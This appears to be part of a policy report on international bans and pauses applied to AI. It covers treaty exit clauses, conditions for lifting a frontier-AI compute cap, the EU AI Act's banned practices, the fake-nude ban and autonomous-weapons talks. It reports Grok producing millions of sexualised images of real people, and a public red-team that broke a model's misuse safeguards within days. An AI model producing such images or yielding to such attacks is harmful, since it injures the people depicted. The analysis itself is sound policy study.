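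The departures damaged the treaty more than the fall in membership suggests. It had 166 parties on 1 December 2025. Since then five have left and Lebanon has joined, leaving 162. Those five were among the members with the most reason to expect an invasion, so their promise not to use mines mattered more than that of a country with no likely enemy.

The destroyed stockpiles will delay them only a little, because mines are simple devices. Poland said in December 2025 that it would start making them again. By November 2026, Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) described Europe as planning for anti-personnel mines after decades of prohibition. Advanced chip factories are much harder to rebuild, so closing them would make a ban on AI harder to reverse. MIRI's draft agreement would keep most of them open under supervision, because people would still need chips for permitted AI.

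### The American ban on supersonic flight

In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land. Aircraft at that speed create shock waves that people on the ground hear as a loud boom. In 1964 the government had tested public tolerance of the booms by flying military jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with the noise. Aerospace America traces the ban to complaints about military tests like these.

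The ban restricted speed because nobody knew how to write a good rule about noise. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), researchers in 1973 couldn't identify an acceptable level of boom, and the technology for monitoring booms was limited. Even then, the agency said quiet supersonic flight might one day be possible, and it let companies apply for permission to run tests.

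For decades few companies had much reason to fight the rule. Congress had stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971. The Anglo-French Concorde flew mainly over the Atlantic and retired in 2003.

Newer aircraft can sometimes keep the boom from reaching the ground. Sound travels faster in the warmer air lower down, which bends the shock waves back upwards. If the aircraft flies high enough and only slightly faster than sound, the waves turn back before they reach the ground. In January 2025 the American start-up Boom Supersonic did this with a small test plane. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days.

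The FAA missed that deadline and proposed a new rule on 30 June 2026. It would let aircraft fly at any speed as long as the pressure from their sonic boom was no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot at ground level, compared with about 2 for Concorde. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* reports that the public could comment until 17 August, and that the House of Representatives and a Senate committee had each approved a bill to force the change. The FAA doesn't appear to have issued a final rule by early December, so the 1973 ban is still in force. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*, describes the proposal as the first of several steps, with further noise standards due by mid-2027.

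Technology was probably not the only cause. Trump's order was called "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight", and rivalry with other countries was part of its appeal. Few Americans under 50 have lived with regular sonic booms, which may have made repeal easier, though nobody can separate that from the effect of quieter aircraft. The proposal still protects people on the ground from noise, which was the original reason for the ban.

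Limits on training compute resemble the 1973 rule. They restrict something officials can measure because nobody can yet measure the danger itself. If researchers learned to show that a large model was safe, its developer could fairly object to a rule based on size alone.

### Permanent bans and pauses

A pause is easier to accept than a permanent ban, because nobody has to give up the technology for good. But pauses are difficult to end, and past ones have gone wrong in different ways.

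In October 2014 the American government stopped funding experiments that could make influenza and two related groups of coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after adopting a procedure for reviewing such work. Lifting it was simple because the same government set the condition and decided when it had been met. But officials could meet the condition by adopting a procedure, without showing that the research was safe. People kept arguing about the danger, and in May 2025 the government ordered another pause. The American superintelligence bill has a similar weakness, since its pause on advanced AI could end before anybody had learned how to control the systems.

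The pause on commercial whaling, by contrast, never ended. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial hunting from 1986 and to review the decision by 1990. Its scientists then worked out a cautious method for setting catches. But lifting the pause needed three-quarters of the votes, and many members had come to oppose whaling altogether. The chairman of the scientific committee resigned in 1993 because the commission wouldn't adopt the method. In 2019 Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling.

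### How past treaties end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Finke considers how an agreement to limit AI should end. The paper begins with eight earlier agreements, counting the two ozone treaties as one.

| Treaty | Planned length | Notice needed to leave | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan, which ended it for everyone |
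| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made permanent | Three months | North Korea, though others dispute it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol, 1985 and 1987 | Unlimited | One year, after the first four | Nobody |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, 1991 | 15 years, with extensions | Six months | Nobody; it expired |
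| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | Unlimited | One year, after the first three | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | One year, but not during a war | Nobody |

None of these treaties specifies conditions for ending it for all members because it has done its job. Some set dates, but these don't depend on whether the danger has passed. Most of the detail covers early withdrawal by a single state. Several treaties allow a state to withdraw if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, and the state itself decides whether they have.

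Drafters could leave out an exit clause, as the UN Charter does. Under the general law of treaties, a state then usually can't withdraw unless the other parties consent or circumstances have changed fundamentally. Finke thinks circumstances might change that much if a state outside an AI agreement had a realistic chance of overtaking the members. Ukraine's "suspension" of the landmine treaty suggests that a frightened government may act without legal permission.

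### What could end a limit on AI

Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap the compute used in training. They would then raise the cap in steps as conditions were met. Finke rates several possible conditions by how well they reflect the real danger and how easily everyone could check them.

| Condition for raising the cap | Reflects the danger | Easy to check | Main weakness |
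|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | The danger may not have passed |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Safe use of weak models proves little about strong ones |
| One global AI project, jointly controlled | Medium | High | States may never agree to create it |
| Progress in safety research and in society's preparations | High | Medium | Nobody knows how much progress is enough |

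The rating for the last condition looks too high, because people can't check progress against a standard that nobody has written. Finke gives an example of how hard it is to write one. In a study of safeguards against misuse, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers to ten test questions, and none succeeded on all ten. When the researchers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Treaty members who relied on the first result would have declared the system safe too early.

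Finke therefore recommends postponing the problem. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. The parties would have to approve these conditions, and if they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

The plan is weakest when the parties are deadlocked. Governments that can't agree on conditions may not agree on an extension either, and if the agreement then lapses, the government most eager to resume is free to do so. If the limits stayed until everyone agreed to lift them, the most cautious government could keep them in place, and an impatient one might walk out, as Japan did over whaling. Drafters have to choose which of these risks to accept.

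A party could also withdraw after four months' notice if something extraordinary happened. Finke chose this period because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before an outsider caught up. Finke would drop this clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. The short notice would also help a member that wanted to leave and race, since the others would have only four months to change its mind.

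### Who would decide that superintelligence is safe

The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't specify who would judge whether its two conditions, scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, have been met. The 2015 summit on embryo editing set a similar pair of conditions, and He Jiankui went ahead three years later although no official body had ruled that they were met.

Scientific consensus is less objective than it sounds, because somebody has to choose the scientists. A government could appoint optimists to the panel if it wanted to resume development, or pessimists if it wanted to continue the ban. Even an honest survey could be hard to interpret. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, most put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, but that is not a consensus that the technology is safe.

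Finke suggests asking an expert council narrower questions. The council might require mathematical proof that a system can't produce certain harmful results, or a full explanation of how a model reaches its answers. Experts would agree more easily on whether a developer had met such a standard. They could still disagree about whether meeting it was enough, and Finke doesn't claim that any one of these conditions would be.

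Public support depends on whose opinion counts and, as the American polls show, on the alternatives pollsters offer. An elected legislature could decide by vote, but Congress doesn't represent people in China or India, who would face the same danger. In practice, the governments that signed a ban would probably decide when to lift it, and scientists and voters could only pressure them.

### Whether a pause leads to a sudden jump

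Some opponents of a pause fear that progress would build up during it and arrive all at once when it ended. Suppose governments stop all frontier training for three years, and each year the number of AI chips doubles and training methods become three times as efficient. By the end, there are 8 times as many chips and training methods are 27 times as efficient, so the first new models could use 216 times as much effective compute as the last ones. Without a pause, developers would have reached that level over several generations of models, with a chance to discover problems in each.

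AI capabilities would jump less at the end of a cap on compute than at the end of a complete halt. Developers could use better methods as they found them, so models would keep improving under the cap, and the jump would come mainly from the extra chips. But Finke warns that developers who expect a cap to expire can spend the final months preparing to expand. They would also know when to lobby against renewal.

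The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The world total was 116 tests in 1958, none in 1959, 3 in 1960, 71 in 1961 and a record 178 in 1962. The jump didn't cancel out the pause, since tests averaged 63 a year from 1959 to 1962, well below the 1958 total. However, 1958 was unusually busy because the three countries rushed to finish tests before they stopped.

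Supporters of a pause have several replies. Governments could limit how many chips and better methods accumulate during the pause, as MIRI's draft tries to do by monitoring chip production and restricting research. Companies would also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train new models, though they would still want many chips to run existing models. And governments could lift the limits slowly. If they tripled the permitted effective compute every six months, developers would need about two and a half years to use the whole 216-fold increase. A slow release would work only if inspections continued after the pause officially ended.

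Supporters can also accept that some jump is likely and still prefer the pause. If developers only caught up to where they would have been anyway, the world would have gained up to three years to prepare. How useful that time would be depends on what safety researchers could learn during it. Those who think safety research requires more capable models would expect researchers to learn little. Others point out that nobody fully understands the existing models, so researchers would still have plenty to study.

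## Bans on particular uses of AI

Most AI bans already in law or under negotiation forbid a particular use, whereas a ban on superintelligence would forbid a capability regardless of its intended use. The same face-recognition model can unlock a phone, check a passport or identify a protester in a crowd, and a legislature can outlaw the last of these while allowing the other two. Such a rule applies to the person who misuses the model or the company that sells a product for the forbidden purpose.

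People accept bans on particular uses of AI more readily than bans on the technology itself, because they can still use the model for everything else. But anyone who decides to break a use ban already has the technology, just as countries still had gas stockpiles under the Geneva Protocol, and officials tend to discover the violation only after it has hurt someone.

### The European Union's list

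The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, lists practices that it forbids outright. The original list has applied since 2 February 2025.

| Forbidden practice | Main limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people into harmful decisions | The harm must be significant, so ordinary advertising is legal |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour | The harm must be significant |
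| Scoring people on their social behaviour or character | Applies when the score leads to unfair treatment or treatment in an unrelated part of life; ordinary credit scoring is legal |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone | Police may use AI to support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime |
| Building face-recognition databases by mass collection of images from the internet or security cameras | Targeted collection is outside the ban |
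| Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Using faces or other biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully collected data |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Searching for missing people and certain victims, preventing an imminent attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes |

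These rules depend on how a system is used. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre may use software to detect anger in its customers' voices, but not to monitor the emotions of its staff. An inspector therefore could not tell from the software alone whether the call centre was breaking the law.

Police can use the exception for live face recognition only if their country has passed a law allowing it and a judge or an independent authority has approved the use. In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. The Act exempts military and national security uses altogether, which probably made it much easier for governments to accept.

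National regulators enforce the list and have been able to impose fines since August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). A small company with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €140,000, though a regulator can also order its product off the market.

No regulator appears to have announced a fine under the list so far, and several governments were late in choosing who would enforce it. Older privacy law offers the clearest guide to how enforcement may work. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company, €30.5 million for building a face-recognition database from billions of online photos. Clearview replied that it had no offices or customers in the EU and that European law did not apply to it. Fines have little effect on a company that has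 no assets in Europe to seize.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including Budapest's Pride march. Attending one was a minor offence, far less serious than the crimes for which the EU's AI Act allows live face recognition. But the Act's ban on police face recognition covers only "real-time" identification, and officials who compare recorded footage with a database later face lighter rules. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Hungarian system counted as "real-time". The march went ahead in June with at least 100,000 people, and police said afterwards that they would not pursue those who attended.

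### The ban on apps that make fake nudes

A scandal prompted the newest item on the list. In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would edit photos of real women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes, and would post the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group projected these figures from a sample of 20,000 images, but even a large error would leave a very large number.

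Grok's developer, xAI, first limited image editing on X to paying users, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. In January the European Commission opened an investigation into X under its law on online platforms. The Commission could penalize X under that law for how it handled the risk, but the AI Act's list of banned uses did not expressly cover tools for making such images.

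In spring 2026 the European Parliament and national governments added a ban to the Digital Omnibus, a bill the European Commission had proposed in November 2025, mainly to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. The ban covers AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. It took effect on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and companies had until 2 December to comply. The whole process took eleven months, and it helped that almost nobody would defend the product in public.

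As the negotiators described it in May, the ban has three parts. Companies can't sell or release an AI system made to produce such images. They can't release a more general system without reasonable measures to prevent it from producing them. And organisations can't use AI to make them. The second rule goes further than the rest of the list because it makes a developer responsible for what a general-purpose model produces for its users.

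Apps and websites are the easiest targets. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 55 apps of this kind in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with more than 700 million combined downloads. If regulators can get Google and Apple to remove the apps, they don't need to find every developer. They can also press search engines, advertisers and payment companies to stop dealing with the websites.

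Downloaded models are much harder to control. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models adapted to imitate particular individuals, nearly all of them women. Users had downloaded them about 15 million times. Someone can make such a model from as few as 20 photos and run it on a good home computer. Under the new rule, regulators can act against whoever publishes one in the EU, since the Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't cover forbidden practices. They can also put pressure on the sites that host these models. Civitai, one of the largest, banned models of real people in May 2025 after pressure from payment companies.

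None of this affects the copies people already have. The AI Act's duties on users also exclude purely personal use, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home isn't breaking that ban. Such cases are left to criminal law. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm, and some already go further. The ban on apps will probably stop many casual users, who would never install an image model themselves, but do little to stop determined ones. Export controls on encryption had roughly the same effect, but here each casual user who gives up may spare somebody real harm.

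### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The longest attempt to ban a use of AI concerns weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) traces it to UN investigators and campaigners. In 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a treaty against "fully autonomous weapons". The next year a UN investigator, Christof Heyns, urged countries to declare national moratoriums. Blanchard and Goussac suggest that governments felt no urgency because the weapons of the time had caused little public outrage.

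Experts began meeting in 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that produced the ban on blinding lasers. In 2019 they adopted 11 principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon. They couldn't agree on whether to write a treaty. In 2021 the United States rejected a binding agreement and proposed a voluntary code of conduct, according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021).

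The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. The laser ban still passed because no major power cared enough to stop it. The UN General Assembly decides by vote instead, and it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with American support. In 2025 the United States and Russia both voted against that year's resolution, but it passed by 164 to 6. In October 2026, 163 states supported another, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions can call for talks but aren't binding.

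Support for a treaty is somewhat narrower. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign, counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules. According to WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation, just over 70 were ready to start negotiating from the experts' draft, up from about 40 before a meeting in March.

### What the draft would forbid

The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator stepping in, even if a person chose the type of target beforehand. It would cover a drone sent to destroy any tank it finds in a valley, but not one that spots a tank and waits for approval.

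The outright bans are modest, since most of what they cover is already illegal with any weapon. States couldn't use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or otherwise can't comply with the laws of war, or one whose effects can't be anticipated and limited as those laws require. The more demanding provisions are worded as things states "should" do. States should limit the area, duration, types of target and number of attacks, make sure people can switch the weapon off in time, and stop it from significantly changing its own mission through learning in the field.

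Some governments objected even to that. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report from later that month that American and Russian diplomats had forced out several safeguards on the last day, including a human check on targets selected by AI. Tan's summary for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that they removed requirements for the weapons to work "predictably" and "reliably". The American and Russian delegations each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller countries struggled to keep up with the changes.

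### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. The chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States wanted five more years of talks towards a voluntary agreement, while Britain, Germany and France suggested negotiating first and settling the agreement's legal status later, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

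*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how most delegations backed the chair's plan early in the week and then gave it up. By Thursday evening, every important phrase had rival wordings. On Friday night the "protocol" became an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts. Under the text at about two on Saturday morning, experts would still "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

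The experts will now work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. This is progress, but very little. The experts' previous task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025). After three years they may write the instrument itself, and any party can still stop it from becoming law.

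Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that its supporters will have to pursue it outside the convention. They could follow the example of the campaign against landmines. Jurist cites a campaign count of 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one, which would be more than enough for a treaty. But the treaty would probably begin without the United States, Russia and Israel, whose armies are among the most likely to use the weapons.

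### The arguments over a treaty

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons argue that the laws of war assume a human decides whether to attack. A commander has to judge whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive compared with the attack's military value, and supporters doubt that a machine can make that judgement. If a machine kills the wrong people, it can't stand trial, and prosecutors may struggle to show that the officer who launched it meant to commit a crime. An ICRC (2026) working paper proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, also wants that ban, as well as one on systems whose effects people can't adequately predict or control.

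In a paper of 4 November, quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the United States replies that existing law already covers these weapons. It argues that voluntary rules are quicker to agree and update, and avoid creating one set of laws for countries that ratify a treaty and another for the rest. It also argues that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians, so restricting it could lead to more deaths. Türkiye takes a similar position on the law, insisting, according to a UN transcript, that the experts' work should not lead to a binding agreement.

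Some autonomous functions do protect civilians, such as a munition that disables itself if it misses. But this supports a carefully drafted treaty more than no treaty, and the claim about civilian safety rests largely on what armies say about their own weapons. The argument about speed is weaker, because these talks have lasted twelve years without producing even a voluntary code. When the experts agreed on a non-binding text, the United States helped remove the human check on targets from it.

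Blanchard and Goussac interviewed diplomats from every region and found that governments' private views were more varied than simply for or against a treaty. The United States itself has joined other countries in proposing draft articles with prohibitions based on existing law. There may be enough common ground for a narrow agreement, though September's cuts suggest that it is shrinking.

### What current wars have changed

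It is probably too late for the pre-emptive ban that campaigners hoped for. Armies have already used semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and The Straits Times mentions media reports of early use of fully autonomous ones in Ukraine. Armies use these weapons partly because a drone that can finish an attack alone still works after the enemy jams the radio link to its human pilot. A weapon under constant human control is the obvious substitute, but it works less well in the conditions that armies now expect.

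War has also blurred the line between advising and deciding. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of The Washington Post's report, says the American military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. If people approved each strike, the system wasn't an autonomous weapon under the draft. But giving each target even a few minutes would have required a large staff working in parallel, and a tired officer who approves whatever appears on the screen has little control over the decision.

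These wars could still help the campaign. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) links the latest calls for a treaty to the spread of such weapons. Campaigners will be able to point to victims, as opponents of landmines did. So far, though, the governments that matter most have given more weight to the military lesson.

### Whether campaigners copied the wrong bans

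In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue that the campaign against autonomous weapons followed the model of successful campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, although autonomous weapons differ from all three. People can photograph, count and destroy landmines, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to a drone, a tank or a submarine, so there is no single object to ban.

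Rosert and Sauer also think the campaign relied too heavily on the danger to civilians. That argument worked against landmines, which can't distinguish a soldier from a child. It gets weaker as machines improve, and it would fail if they became better than soldiers at distinguishing civilians from combatants. Rosert and Sauer prefer the argument that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They also want states to promise to keep human control over the use of force, which avoids having to define a forbidden weapon.

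Their point about functions seems right, and it matches Crootof's doubts about using the laser ban as a model. The dignity argument is weaker, since killing someone with an artillery shell from thirty kilometres away doesn't respect their dignity much either. The campaign has since improved its framing by asking for duties of human control as well as prohibitions. Most governments have accepted that approach, but Russia and the United States blocked it, which suggests that military value was a bigger obstacle than the campaign's choice of model.

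### Comparing the three

| Condition | Original EU list | Fake-nude apps | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear line | Mixed; terms such as "real-time" and "significant" harm invite argument | Clear for apps made for the purpose, less so for general tools | Disputed |
| Substitutes | Good for most uses | Lawful image tools | Human-controlled weapons, which jamming can defeat |
| Buy-in | EU governments, after exempting national security | Broad | Most states, but not the United States or Russia |
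| Checking | Complaints and company records | Easy in app stores, very hard on home computers | No agreed method; the software is invisible from outside |
| Enforcement | Large fines on paper | Fines and removal from stores, weak against foreign or anonymous makers | None agreed |

The two European bans show that governments can outlaw uses of AI without stopping its development, and can do so quickly when the victims are visible and few people or companies would lose from the ban. They are weak evidence about whether superintelligence could be banned, because that ban could hurt some of the world's richest companies. The European bans also cover only uses that someone chooses, so they don't address the accidents that most worry people who want to ban superintelligence.

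The rule on reasonable safeguards comes closer to what a ban on superintelligence would need. It applies before any harm occurs and holds developers responsible for what a model can do, as the British bill's rules on dangerous skills would. But safeguards that stopped 95% of fake nudes would still do a great deal of good, whereas a ban on superintelligence might need to be more reliable than that.

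Autonomous weapons are the better test of whether rival powers will give up a military advantage, and the result so far is discouraging. But an autonomous drone mostly endangers the other side, so a government that fully understands the risk can still want one, whereas it would not want a superintelligence it couldn't control. The United States and China could also negotiate directly, as they did over nuclear decisions in 2024, without the consent of 126 other states.
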